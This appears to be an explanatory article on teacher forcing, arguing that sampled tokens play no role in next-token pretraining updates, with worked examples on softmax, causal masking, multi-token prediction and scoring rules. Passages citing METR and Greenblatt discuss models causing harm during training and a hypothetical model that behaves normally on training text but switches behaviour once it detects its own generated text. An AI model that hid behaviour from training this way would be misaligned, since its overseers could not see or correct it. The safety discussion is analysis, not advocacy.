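# Teacher Forcing and Why Sampled Outputs Play No Role in Next-Token Pretraining

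## Next-token pretraining and the claim that samples do not matter

Teacher forcing is a way of training models that produce sequences, such as sentences. At every step, the model receives the true earlier part of the sequence as input, even where its own output would have been different. Developers use teacher forcing to pretrain large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model goes through a huge amount of existing text and predicts what comes next at each point. It does not write any text itself, so a word it might have produced has no influence on what it learns at this stage.

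### Tokens, probabilities and weights

A language model works on tokens, which are units of text, such as words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. Its input is a prefix, the tokens before a given position. Its output is a list of scores called logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

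The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through an example with a four-word vocabulary. After the prefix "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Nothing so far has picked a word. To get text out of the model, a program has to add a further operation, sampling, which draws one token at random according to the probabilities, like the roll of a weighted die. In the example "all" would come up about 44 times in a hundred and "that" about eight times. (A program can also take the most probable token every time, which goes by the name of greedy decoding. There is no randomness in that, but it is still a separate operation that comes after the probabilities, and everything below about sampled tokens holds for greedily chosen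 ones too.)

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns a prefix into logits. Training changes the weights to reduce a measure of error. In pretraining, this measure is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, averaged over positions. If the next token in the stored text is "all", the loss at that position is −log 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is −log 0.08, or about 2.53. The training program then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a small change to each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent, and one round of it on one batch of text is a training step.

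The text comes from a corpus, mostly pages that programs have collected from the web. One well-known corpus, C4, holds 156 billion tokens. Nobody has to label the text, since the next word already serves as the correct answer. The corpus exists before the training step begins, and the step adds nothing to it.

### Two procedures with one name

"Next-token prediction" usually refers to two different procedures. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) complain that people conflate the two in debates about language models, and they define each separately.

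They call one of them autoregressive inference. A plainer name is free-running generation. It starts from a prompt p. For i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the program draws a token r̂ᵢ from the probabilities that the model gives after

p, r̂₁, …, r̂ᵢ₋₁

where the hats mark tokens that came out of the model. Each new token joins the prefix, so every draw alters the input to all later draws. In the textbook example, a draw of "all" makes the prefix "So long and thanks for all", after which the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77. A draw of "that" would have led to a different prefix, different probabilities and probably a different sentence.

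The other procedure is teacher-forced training. Here the data supply both the prompt p and the true response r. At position i the model receives

p, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁

with no hats, and its target is the true token rᵢ. Training looks for the weights that make the sum of log-probabilities, Σ log P(rᵢ | p, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁), as large as possible on average over the data. Apart from the sign and the averaging over positions, that is the cross-entropy loss again. Bachmann and Nagarajan divide each sequence into a prompt and a response because they study problem-solving tasks. Ordinary pretraining makes no such division, but their definition still fits it if one leaves the prompt empty and treats the whole document as the response.

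In teacher-forced training, the text the model reads and the answer it is scored against both come from the stored text. In free-running generation, the model reads the prompt followed by its own output, which is not scored because there is no correct answer to compare it with, and the weights do not change.

People easily confuse pretraining with generation because both use the same weights to compute the same kind of probabilities, and pretraining prepares the model to generate. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A model that had learned all of these conditional probabilities exactly could therefore generate text with the same statistics as the corpus, one token at a time.

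Real models are not exact, so their errors can accumulate in free-running generation. Bachmann and Nagarajan consider a model with a 1 percent chance of error at every token. Over 200 generated tokens, the chance of at least one error is above 0.86. Errors do not build up this way under teacher forcing. A bad prediction at the tenth token adds to the loss there, but the model still predicts the eleventh token from the true text.

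### Where the term comes from

The term "teacher forcing" is decades older than today's language models. Writers usually trace it to Williams and Zipser's *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (1989). Recurrent networks feed their state at one moment back into themselves at the next, so an early error can throw off everything after it. In a passage reproduced in Machine Learning Mastery's tutorial *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*, Williams and Zipser describe a technique, already "frequently used in dynamical supervised learning tasks", that replaces a unit's actual output with a "teacher signal", the desired value, in the computation that follows. "We call this technique teacher forcing", they write.

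The name was in use slightly before the journal article. Pearlmutter (1988), *Learning State Space Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks*, a report dated December 31, already has a section on teacher forcing and credits the technique to a technical report that Williams and Zipser published that November. The technique was attractive at the time because, they reported, it radically improved learning time. Pearlmutter (1990), *Dynamic Recurrent Neural Networks*, a later survey, adds that others had difficulty using it on networks with more hidden units, the internal units with no desired output of their own. The survey also treats some of Michael Jordan's earlier networks, which predate the name, as a special case of the technique.

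Pearlmutter's survey explains "forcing" literally, as "jamming the desired output values into units as the network runs". It adds that the program must measure the error before it overwrites the outputs, because afterwards every forced output would be correct and there would be nothing to learn from. The network's own output was therefore only compared with the right answer, not fed back into the network.

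Language model pretraining is still called teacher forcing, although it involves little forcing. Nearly all language models use a network design called the transformer, which takes the stored text directly as its input during training. A rule called the causal mask stops each position from reading later ones. The model's outputs are not fed back in as input, so there is no need to overwrite them with the correct text.

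### The inertness claim

The claim at issue is this: given the starting weights, the data and the order of the data, the weights after an ordinary next-token pretraining step do not depend on any token sampled from the model. A convenient name for it is the inertness claim. In symbols,

θ′ = F(θ, B)

where θ stands for the weights before the step, B for the batch of stored text, θ′ for the weights after the step and F for everything the training program does in between. (F includes the program's settings, any running averages that it keeps from earlier steps, and any random numbers that it uses for other purposes.) No sampled token is among the inputs to F, and F does not draw one along the way.

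Suppose an engineer adds a line to the training code that samples a token at every position and writes it to a log file. After "So long and thanks for", the sampled token might be "all" in one run and "that" in another. The updated weights will be the same in both runs, and the same as without the added line, provided the extra draws do not disturb the random numbers that the rest of the program uses. Changing a single word of the training text, however, will generally change the weights.

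In the LessWrong essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, the pseudonymous writer janus (2023) calls the pretraining goal "consequence-blind" because the training text already exists and, on the usual assumption, its content does not depend on what the model predicts. If a model could choose its own words and lost points for every surprise, it would do well to steer towards dull, repetitive text. Pretraining does not reward this strategy, since the next stretch of text is the same whatever the model predicted. The inertness claim is narrower than janus's claim about incentives and easier to check, because it concerns only what goes into a computation.

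The claim comes up mostly in discussions of whether a model could do harm before its training is finished. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), a post by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, warns that the risks from AI pursuing unintended goals could arise even during training. *The Missing Half* (2026) observes that most safety research has concentrated on deployment. If the inertness claim is right, a model in ordinary pretraining cannot use sampled words to influence its next update. That would rule out one possible route to harm, but others would still need to be examined.

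### What the claim does not imply

The claim that samples do not matter is modest, but people tend to read too much into it. The model's predictions do affect its training, since the loss is computed entirely from the probabilities the model assigns to the true tokens, yet some conclude that they have no effect. This misreading is partly due to wording. Jurafsky and Martin write that in moving to the next word "we ignore what the model predicted", which a reader could take to mean that the prediction is never used. They mean only that the prediction does not become input, and in the same passage they use it to compute the loss.

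Cross-entropy loss is computed from the probability the model gives the true next word, so the model doesn't have to generate a word. Machine Learning Mastery's example could also mislead readers about this. In it, a model learning a nursery rhyme generates "a" where the text has "Mary", and the program calculates the error, discards "a" and feeds in "Mary". If one model gives the true next word a probability of 0.44 and another gives it 0.9, a single draw from each might well produce the same word, yet their losses at that position differ by a factor of almost eight.

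Saying that a model trained this way cannot plan also inflates the claim. Although training scores only the next token, janus points out that looking further ahead helps predict it. To predict a strong chess player's move, for example, it is useful to work out what the opponent will do several moves later.

There is also small-scale experimental evidence. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports on tiny models trained on 64-token pieces of simple children's stories. Some were ordinary transformers. In others, the researchers prevented training from shaping the computation at one position to help later positions. The restricted models ended with a loss of 3.29, against 2.53 for the ordinary ones. Assuming natural logarithms, these losses correspond to typical probabilities for the true token of about 1 in 27 and 1 in 13. *Do language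 models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) reports a similar comparison, with signs that models that learned to multiply prepare useful information for later positions. This is much less than planning in the everyday sense, but more than a learner that strictly handled one token at a time would do.

Bachmann and Nagarajan supply the best evidence on the other side. Their test problem is a graph in which several paths lead out from a central start node, and only one of them reaches the goal. The prompt lists all the connections and names the start and the goal, and the model must write out the right path. Tracing the path backwards from the goal is an easy solution, but teacher forcing makes this solution hard to learn. Once the true prefix includes the first node on the path, the model can find each later node by looking up the only connection that leads onwards. This shortcut works for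 nearly every token but doesn't help with the one hard step, choosing which path to take at the start. Transformers and Mamba, which has a different architecture, both failed at the task even on new graphs of the same kind as those in training. Training the model to predict several future tokens at once fixed the failure in some settings.

So teacher forcing can interfere with learning to plan, at least on problems with this structure. The true text in the prefix causes the failure. Sampled tokens play no part in either the failure or the successes, and the claim that samples do not matter leaves open how well a pretrained model can plan.

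A pretraining run is still connected to the world, contrary to the last of the inflated versions of the inertness claim. The claim holds "given the data", which means it takes the batch as fixed and leaves open how the text got there. In the 2026 experiment, for instance, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote the children's stories. janus warns that the assumption of independent data breaks down once models train on text from AI systems, and more so where that text is correlated with the behavior of the model being trained. A sample that someone posts online today can turn up in a batch next year, where it will move the weights as any other text would. That training step still satisfies the inertness claim, because by then the sample is stored text. Developers can also read samples from a half-trained model and change their plans. A thief could copy the weights, a danger that METR also raises, even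 if the model had never produced any text.

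## How a whole passage is trained in one parallel pass

The short passage "the cat sat down" can illustrate the first half of a training step. For simplicity, we treat each word as one token. A program called a tokenizer has replaced each token with its number in the vocabulary, so the passage on disk is a list of four integers, say 5, 12, 31, 8.

### The one-token shift

Training requires an input and a target at each position, and the same list of tokens supplies both. The training program copies the list and moves the copy one place to the left, so each token lines up with the one that follows it in the text.

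| Position | Input token | Prefix for the prediction | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | the | cat |
| 2 | cat | the cat | sat |
| 3 | sat | the cat sat | down |
| 4 | down | the cat sat down | none |

The prefix at each position includes that position's input token, because the target is the next token. "The" is never a target because nothing comes before it, and "down" has no target because the passage ends there, so the four tokens give three predictions.

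Programs differ in how they handle the last token of a passage, which has no next token within the passage to serve as its target. The program in *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026), which describes an experimental model, reads 1,025 consecutive tokens from the file, then uses the first 1,024 as input and the last 1,024 as targets. It cuts the file at fixed intervals regardless of where documents begin, so a passage can start in the middle of a sentence.

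The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which trains the open Olmo models, pads the end instead. Its get_labels function, in *Source code for olmo_core.data.utils*, copies the input tokens, drops the first one and fills the gap at the end with −100, a value that marks positions for the loss function to skip. For "the cat sat down" the result is 12, 31, 8, −100. The function's only inputs are the batch of stored text and the skip value, so the targets cannot depend on anything the model would have written.

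### The causal mask

The whole passage goes into the transformer at once. The target at position 2, "sat", is also the input at position 3, so if the computation at position 2 had access to position 3, the model could copy the answer. Its loss would fall almost to zero without the model learning anything useful about language.

A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, at every position in the passage. In a standard transformer, information moves between positions only through attention. For each position, attention scores every position, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and adds up information from those positions in proportion to their weights.

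The causal mask replaces the score of every later position with minus infinity before the softmax. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, later positions get a weight of exactly zero. Suppose that at position 2 the scores are 1.0 for "the", 2.0 for "cat", 3.0 for "sat" and 0.5 for "down". Without the mask, "sat" would receive 63 percent of the weight. With the mask, "the" receives 27 percent, "cat" receives 73 percent, and "sat" and "down" receive none.

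As long as every layer has the mask, the answer can't leak through indirectly over several layers. After the first layer, the hidden state at position 2 depends only on "the" and "cat". The second layer combines the hidden states at positions 1 and 2, and neither contains anything from "sat". The same reasoning applies to every layer above. The logits at position 2 are therefore what they would have been if the text had ended after "cat", apart from rounding. Changing "sat" to "ran" in the stored text would change the target and the loss at position 2, but not the logits there.

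So a single pass gives the same three useful predictions as separate runs on "the", "the cat" and "the cat sat".

Newer models restrict attention further to save computation, but they still prevent each position from using later tokens. In the models that *Olmo 3* (2025) describes, three out of every four layers limit each position to a window of 4,096 earlier tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that compress the stored information about every 4 or every 128 tokens into a single entry, so that attention has fewer entries to go through. A position in the middle of such a block must not use the entry for its own block, because that entry also contains information about later tokens, possibly including the one being predicted. DeepSeek therefore lets each position use only the entries for earlier blocks, and adds a separate window of 128 recent uncompressed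 tokens to cover the nearby tokens this leaves out.

### One pass or 4,096

The program can process all positions in parallel because it has every input before it starts. The input at position 3 is "sat" whatever the model predicts at position 2, so the computation at position 3 doesn't depend on that prediction.

Suppose instead that position 3 had to receive a token sampled at position 2. The program would have to take position 2 through every layer, compute the probabilities and draw a token, perhaps "ran", before it could begin position 3. It would then have to finish position 3 before it could begin position 4. Faster hardware would shorten each step, but the steps would still have to run in order, because the input to each position would not exist until the previous token had been drawn.

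Teacher forcing needs one forward pass for a passage of 4,096 tokens, while sampling needs about 4,096 passes, each of which depends on the one before. The layers within a pass also have to run in order. For a model with 32 layers, such as the smaller Olmo 3 model, teacher forcing therefore takes 32 layer computations in sequence, and sampling takes about 131,000.

The amount of arithmetic need not differ nearly as much. Text generation programs normally keep their intermediate results for earlier positions in memory, so each new token goes through the layers only once, as it does in training. The total number of multiplications is then about the same either way. (A program that threw these results away and processed the whole prefix again for every token would handle 1 + 2 + … + 4,096 positions, or about 8.4 million. That is roughly 2,000 times as many as the single pass.)

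Elapsed time differs because a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip most models train on, can do thousands of multiplications at once. A pass over 4,096 positions uses much of that capacity, but a pass over one position leaves most of the chip idle and still requires fetching the model's weights from memory. Generating many passages at once uses more of the chip but doesn't make any single passage finish sooner.

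In *Parallel Scheduled Sampling*, Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues (2019) measured how much sampling slows training. They trained a small transformer, with about a million parameters, to write dialogue replies, and truncated inputs and outputs at 512 tokens. Training ran at 47 steps per second with teacher forcing, but at 0.13, about 360 times slower, with scheduled sampling, which replaces some of the true input tokens with tokens sampled from the model. A parallel version of scheduled sampling ran at 35 steps per second even though it does more operations, so the sequential version was slow because it had to wait for each token before sampling the next, not because of the amount of arithmetic. The exact ratio depends on their code and hardware, but they found the sequential method too slow to run at all on their other, larger tasks.

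### Recurrent networks had to wait anyway

Teacher forcing did not bring this speed to the recurrent networks for which Williams and Zipser named it. In such a network, each state depends on the one before:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the input at position t and hₜ is the state after it. Teacher forcing fixes all the inputs in advance, but h₃ still requires h₂, which requires h₁. A classic recurrent network therefore needs 4,096 successive updates for a 4,096-token passage. Sampling adds only a draw to each update, so it takes relatively little extra time.

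A transformer has no such chain along the text. To compute the hidden state at position 3, a layer needs the states at positions 1 to 3 from the layer below, which are all ready at the same time. Sampled inputs would remove this advantage, so developers of large transformers have a strong practical reason to avoid them in pretraining.

The inertness claim itself does not rest on parallel computation, since it holds for a recurrent network under teacher forcing too.

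### Training and generation side by side

In simplified code, a training step looks like this:

```
tokens  = next_batch_from_disk()
logits  = model(tokens)                 # every position at once
targets = shift_left(tokens)
loss    = cross_entropy(logits, targets)
weights = update(weights, loss)
```

And this is a generation loop:

```
tokens = prompt
repeat until finished:
    logits = model(tokens)
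    tokens.append(sample(softmax(logits[last])))
```

Only the generation loop has the line with `sample`, which adds a drawn token to the input for the next round. The training step has no line that writes to `tokens` after loading them. It doesn't need a loop over positions either, since the logits for the whole passage arrive together. (The cross-entropy function applies softmax internally, which is why softmax does not appear separately in the training step.)

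Real training code is much longer, but it keeps the same division. In Ai2's *Source code for olmo_core.nn.functional.cross_entropy_loss*, the loss function takes the logits and what its documentation calls "ground truth class indices", meaning the ID numbers of the true next tokens. The arguments of get_labels and of the loss function show where the targets come from and what the program compares them with. Ai2 also keeps its sampling code in a package named "generate", apart from the package named "train", but this separation proves little by itself because one package can call another.

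### What a real batch looks like

Ai2 used this codebase to train Olmo 3 in two sizes, with about 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. During the main pretraining stage, each training step for the smaller model used 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 4,194,304 tokens. The last position of each sequence has no target, so a step scored at most 4,193,792 predictions, all on stored text. The larger model used 1,024 sequences of the same length per step.

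The smaller model trained on 512 GPUs, with one sequence per GPU, and each GPU processed about 7,700 tokens per second. A step therefore took a little over a second, including the forward pass, the gradient computation and the update. The whole stage of 5.93 trillion tokens took about 1.4 million steps.

Not every developer has a GPU for each sequence. The makers of *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family of models built mainly for Romanian, trained their 6-billion-parameter model with batches of 2,097,152 tokens. Each GPU held only one 2,048-token sequence at a time. The program went through 256 such rounds and added up the gradients before it changed the weights, a technique called gradient accumulation. (The figures imply that there were four GPUs.)

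These rounds ran one after another only because memory was limited. No round used the result of an earlier one, and the weights stayed the same throughout, so with enough GPUs the team could have run them all at once. Token-by-token sampling has to run in sequence because each pass needs the token that the previous pass produced.

Ai2's newer training code treats a batch in the same way. The GPUs combine their gradients once per update, however many smaller pieces they have split the batch into (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026, *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*).

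Other current models use far larger batches and longer passages. DeepSeek raised the batch size during training to 75.5 million tokens for the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model and 94.4 million for the larger one. The sequences began at about 4,000 tokens and grew in stages to a million. If the model had to sample its own inputs at that final length, a single sequence would need about a million forward passes, one after another.

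### Predicting more than one token ahead

Many recent models also learn to predict tokens further ahead, a method called multi-token prediction. At position 1 of "the cat sat down", the usual target is "cat". Multi-token prediction adds "sat" as a second target, and possibly "down" as a third. This gives the model more feedback from the same text and trains it more directly to prepare for later tokens. The extra targets still come from the stored text, which the program shifts by two or three places as well as by one.

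The two common designs differ in what the extra parts receive as input. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation (2025)* describes a design with parallel heads. The main body of the model computes one hidden state after "the", and several output heads use that state to predict "cat", "sat" and so on separately. The head that predicts "sat" receives no information about which word came between "the" and "sat".

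The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes DeepSeek's sequential design, in which each extra prediction has its own module containing a transformer layer. At position i, the first module combines the main model's hidden state with the embedding of token i+1, which is the list of numbers that represents this token inside the model, and predicts token i+2.

| Position | Main target | Token the module also receives | Module's target |
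|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | sat |
| 2 | sat | sat | down |
| 3 | down | down | none |

At position 1, DeepSeek's module receives "cat", the word that follows "the" in the stored text, even if the main model gave "dog" a higher probability. Sampling could most easily have entered here, because the main model has just computed probabilities for that word and a designer could have drawn the module's input from them. A further module would receive the first module's hidden state and the true token "sat", and would have to predict "down". The modules are therefore also trained with teacher forcing, and all their positions can run in parallel.

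The main model computes its logits at position 1 before the module receives "cat", so the token does not affect the main prediction. The module has to predict "sat", which it has not received.

Each module has its own cross-entropy loss against the true tokens. The program averages these losses, multiplies the average by a weight λ and adds the result to the ordinary loss. DeepSeek-V4 keeps this arrangement from V3 unchanged and uses one extra module. λ was 0.3 for most of training, and DeepSeek lowered it to 0.1 when it began the final reduction of the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

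After training, developers can discard the modules or use them to speed up generation. In speculative decoding, the modules draft the next few tokens using little compute, and the main model then checks all of the drafts in one pass. It can check them in parallel because, as in training, all the tokens already exist. Unlike in training, the modules wrote these tokens, and checking them doesn't change any weights.

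*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use multi-token prediction, and reports that frontier models still train the extra modules against the data. In Teoh's tests on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, three extra modules raised the arithmetic per token by about 26 percent and cut training speed by about 21 percent. The model became slightly worse at ordinary next-token prediction, but its results on programming problems after further training mostly improved.

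Teoh sometimes calls the stored target a "sampled" token, which could confuse readers. In this usage, the token is sampled from the ways real text might have continued, not from the model.

A few research variants take some of the extra targets from the model itself. In Teoh's Soft-MTP, the module that predicts "sat" after seeing "the" learns to match the probabilities that the main model gives one position later, after the true prefix "the cat". The layer that produces the logits still learns from the stored tokens. At 1.2 billion parameters, this brought next-token prediction closer to that of a model trained without any extra modules, though it remained slightly worse on text like the training data. In *LightMTP* (2026), the extra target is the model's own hidden state a few positions later, rather than a token. A stop-gradient treats this target as a constant, so training does not adjust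 it to make the task easier.

In both variants, part of the target comes from the model instead of the stored text. The model computes that part from the true passage, as a full set of probabilities or a hidden state, without sampling any tokens.

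## From logits to weight update without drawing a token

The forward pass over "the cat sat down" produces a list of logits at each position, which the program then uses to compute a change in the weights. At the second position, for example, the prefix is "the cat" and the stored text continues with "sat".

### The gradient at one position

Suppose the vocabulary contains only the four words in the passage, and the model gives a logit of 2 to "down", 1 to "sat" and 0 to both "the" and "cat". Raising e to these powers gives 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 1, which sum to 12.107. Dividing each number by this total gives the probabilities.

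| Token | Logit | Probability | Target | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down | 2 | 0.610 | 0 | 0.610 |
| sat | 1 | 0.225 | 1 | −0.775 |
| the | 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 |
| cat | 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 |

The loss is −log 0.225, or about 1.49. The last column shows how fast the loss would change if each logit rose slightly, and it follows from a short derivation. Write zᵥ for the logit of token v, pᵥ for its probability and y for the true token. By the definition of softmax, log p_y equals z_y minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials, so the loss is

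L = −z_y + log Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

The derivative of the second term with respect to zᵥ is exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ), which is pᵥ. The first term adds −1 if v is the true token and 0 otherwise. The gradient is therefore the vector of predicted probabilities minus a one-hot vector, which has 1 at the true token and 0 everywhere else. Teoh derives the same expression, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as the difference between the probability the model assigned and what actually happened.

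Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit of "sat" and lowers the other three. It lowers "down" the most, because the model gave "down" the highest probability of the three. If the program could subtract the full gradient directly from the logits, one step would raise the probability of "sat" to about 0.50 and reduce the loss to 0.69. If the model had already given "sat" a probability of 0.99, its entry in the gradient would have been only −0.01, and the step would have changed almost nothing.

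A sampler at this position would draw "down" 61 percent of the time and "sat" 22 percent, while greedy decoding would always choose "down". The derivation uses only the logits and the true token, "sat", so neither method's choice affects it. The next position receives "sat" as input regardless of what either method would choose.

### From the logits back to the weights

The program can't change the logits directly, since the model computes them from its weights. So it uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time, from the output back to the input.

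The last part of the model, called the output head, holds a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies its row by the hidden state, number by number, and adds up the products. The gradient for the hidden state after "the cat" is therefore a weighted sum of the four rows:

0.610 · w(down) − 0.775 · w(sat) + 0.083 · w(the) + 0.083 · w(cat)

A step against this gradient moves the hidden state towards the row for "sat" and away from the others. The rows are also weights, and the gradient for each row is the hidden state multiplied by that token's number in the table. The program then works down through the remaining layers in the same way, using the gradient from the layer above and the values it saved during the forward pass.

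It does this for every position in the batch and averages the results. The optimizer then calculates how far to move each weight and updates it. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps running averages of past gradients but uses no random numbers, so the same gradients and averages always give the same update.

Many training programs don't store the full set of probabilities. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a passage of 8,192 tokens would require about 412 million logits. Teoh notes that modern pretraining code commonly computes the cross-entropy loss without holding all of these in memory at once. Sampling at every position would require extra work to get the probabilities.

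A drawn token would also be hard to learn from. If the logit of "sat" rises from 1 to 1.001, its probability rises smoothly, but the sampled token usually stays the same and occasionally jumps to a different one. Differentiating through a jump gives no useful gradient, so reinforcement learning has to estimate its gradients from rewards for sampled text.

### Scoring probabilities instead of guesses

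"The cat" occurs many times in a large corpus, with different continuations. Say "sat" follows it half the time, "down" 30 percent of the time, and "the" and "cat" 10 percent each. Each occurrence gives a gradient of the form in the table, with the 1 at whichever token came next. The average gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the actual frequencies: 0.310 for "down", −0.275 for "sat" and −0.017 for each of the others. This average is zero only when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

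The gradient from a single occurrence is much noisier than this average. Teoh splits that gradient into two parts, one from the model's actual error and one from the chance that the text continued with this word rather than another. The second part averages to zero over many occurrences. All of this noise comes from the text, and drawing tokens from the model would add more without adding information about how "the cat" really continues.

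Statisticians have a name for losses that are lowest, on average, at the true probabilities. They developed the idea to judge forecasts, such as a 70 percent chance of rain. As Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, explain, a scoring rule gives a forecast p a score S(p, i) when outcome i occurs. If the outcomes have true probabilities q, the expected score is

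S(p, q) = Σᵢ qᵢ S(p, i)

The rule is proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than q, and strictly proper if every other forecast scores lower in expectation. The logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome is a strictly proper score. Cross-entropy loss is the negative of this score, so its expected value is lowest only at the true probabilities.

In the example, the model's expected loss after "the cat" is 1.39. A model with exactly the right probabilities would still have a loss of 1.17, because the next word is uncertain. The gap of about 0.23 is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Overconfidence also raises the loss. A model that gave 97 percent to "sat" and 1 percent to each of the other words would favor the most common word, but its expected loss would be 2.32.

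A rule that does use a draw could sample one token from the model and award a point if it matches the text. A model with the true probabilities would average 0.36 points, while one that always produced "sat" would average 0.5. Training on this score would therefore push the model to put all its probability on "sat", even though "down" follows almost a third of the time. So sampling is unnecessary for learning the probabilities, and this obvious way of using it would make them less accurate.

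At a single position, cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model gives the true token, although people often say it scores the whole distribution. Two models that both give "sat" a probability of 0.225 have the same loss there, however they divide the rest. Scoring rules with this property are called local, and Shao and colleagues cite a proof that the logarithmic score is the only proper local scoring rule, apart from rescaling it or adding terms that don't depend on the forecast. The other tokens still matter, because the probabilities must add up to one and because each token is the true continuation somewhere else in the corpus.

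Losses other than cross-entropy also work without sampling. The Brier score, another strictly proper scoring rule, is twice the probability of the true token minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. Shao and colleagues trained models with the Brier score and with a third rule, both of which use only the predicted probabilities and the true token. They report that changing the loss could substantially improve the text the models later generated, including for LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The gradient formula for cross-entropy also works when the target is a full probability distribution, such as one from a teacher model.

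### A hash before its phrase

Being scored on predictions can be very different from being scored on generated text. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives the well-known example of a web page that lists hashes, each followed by the phrase it came from. A hash is a string of random-looking characters that a hash function computes from any text. Computing the hash of a phrase is easy, but recovering the phrase from the hash is practically impossible.

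A forger can easily make an entry for this list by choosing a phrase, computing its hash and writing the hash followed by the phrase. A model scored on how realistic its generated entries look could learn to do this. Generative adversarial networks work roughly this way, using a second network that tries to tell generated examples from real ones.

The forger's method is useless for prediction because the stored entry already has its own hash. Suppose each character of the hash is equally likely to be any of 64. A model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of log 64, or 4.16, on the first character. A model that followed the forger's method would choose its own phrase and might give 99 percent to the first character of that phrase's hash. It would be wrong 63 times out of 64, and its expected loss would be about 8.61. Gradient descent would push it back towards the even spread.

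The phrase comes after the hash, which determines it, but a model can use this only if it can reverse the hash. If there are a million equally likely phrases, a model that can't do this has a total loss of at least 13.8 on the phrase on average, while one that can has a loss close to zero. The person who made the list never had to reverse a hash. Yudkowsky uses the example to argue that predicting a text can require more ability than writing it, so the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond the level of the people who wrote the corpus.

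The same model can predict entries well and still fail to generate valid ones. When it generates an entry, it will produce a random hash and then a phrase that doesn't match, even if its probabilities are as good as any model could manage without breaking the hash.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* (2023) takes the example a step further. Suppose the first 30 tokens of every document are a hash of the next 30, which are random. After 60 tokens, a model can easily check whether the two halves match. They always match in the corpus and almost never match in text the model has generated. The model could therefore predict every training document normally but do something completely different after a mismatch. Teacher forcing would not correct this behavior, because the training text contains no mismatches and so the behavior never affects the loss.

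Greenblatt also gives an example without a hash, in which a model assigns 1 percent probability at every position to a token that never occurs in the corpus. This adds only about 0.01 to the loss, but a generated text of 1,000 tokens will almost certainly contain the token, and after that the model could do anything. These are thought experiments about what the loss permits, and they don't show that real models behave this way. They also don't apply to a perfect predictor, which in the hash example could reverse whatever hash it had just generated.

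Readers have disputed how much follows from Yudkowsky's post. A later reviewer on the post's page accepts that the training task is prediction but objects that this doesn't settle what the trained model is, since a network might predict text by imitating the people who wrote it. Others pointed out that the best possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular model will reach, and no one expects a language model to reverse a good hash function. These objections are reasonable, but they concern the trained model's abilities and inner workings and don't change the description of the loss.

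### The deletion test

Three steps can turn the thought experiment of a sampler that only writes to a log file into a practical test of the claim that sampled outputs play no role in next-token pretraining.

1. Train a model with fixed random seeds and save the final weights.
2. Train it again with the same seeds and a sampler that draws a token from the logits at every position and discards it. Give the sampler its own random number generator.
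3. Compare the two sets of final weights bit by bit.

If the claim is right, both runs will end with identical weights. The first update is the same in both, so the second step starts from the same weights, and so on. A third run with a different sampler seed should also give identical weights, even though the sampler will draw "down" and "sat" in different places.

The comparison is useful only if running the unchanged program twice gives the same weights. The weights may differ because GPUs can add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding, and these small differences can grow over thousands of steps.

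*Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (Thomas, 2026) shows that a training run can be repeated exactly on real hardware. Thomas trained a 163-million-parameter model on about 3.26 billion tokens, using eight GPUs for nearly three and a half hours. More than a month later, he ran the same code with the same seed on a different machine, and the saved files from the two runs were bit-for-bit identical. This surprised him; on another project he had needed extra settings to get the same result. He did not add a sampler, so his experiment provides only the baseline for the test.

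The separate random number generator matters because computers usually produce random numbers from a fixed sequence determined by the seed. If the sampler shares this sequence with the rest of the program, each draw uses up numbers that other parts of the program would have received. A user reported this problem on the forum for PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. In the thread, *Multinomial changing seed*, the user described how inserting an unused random draw anywhere in the training code changed the model's results.

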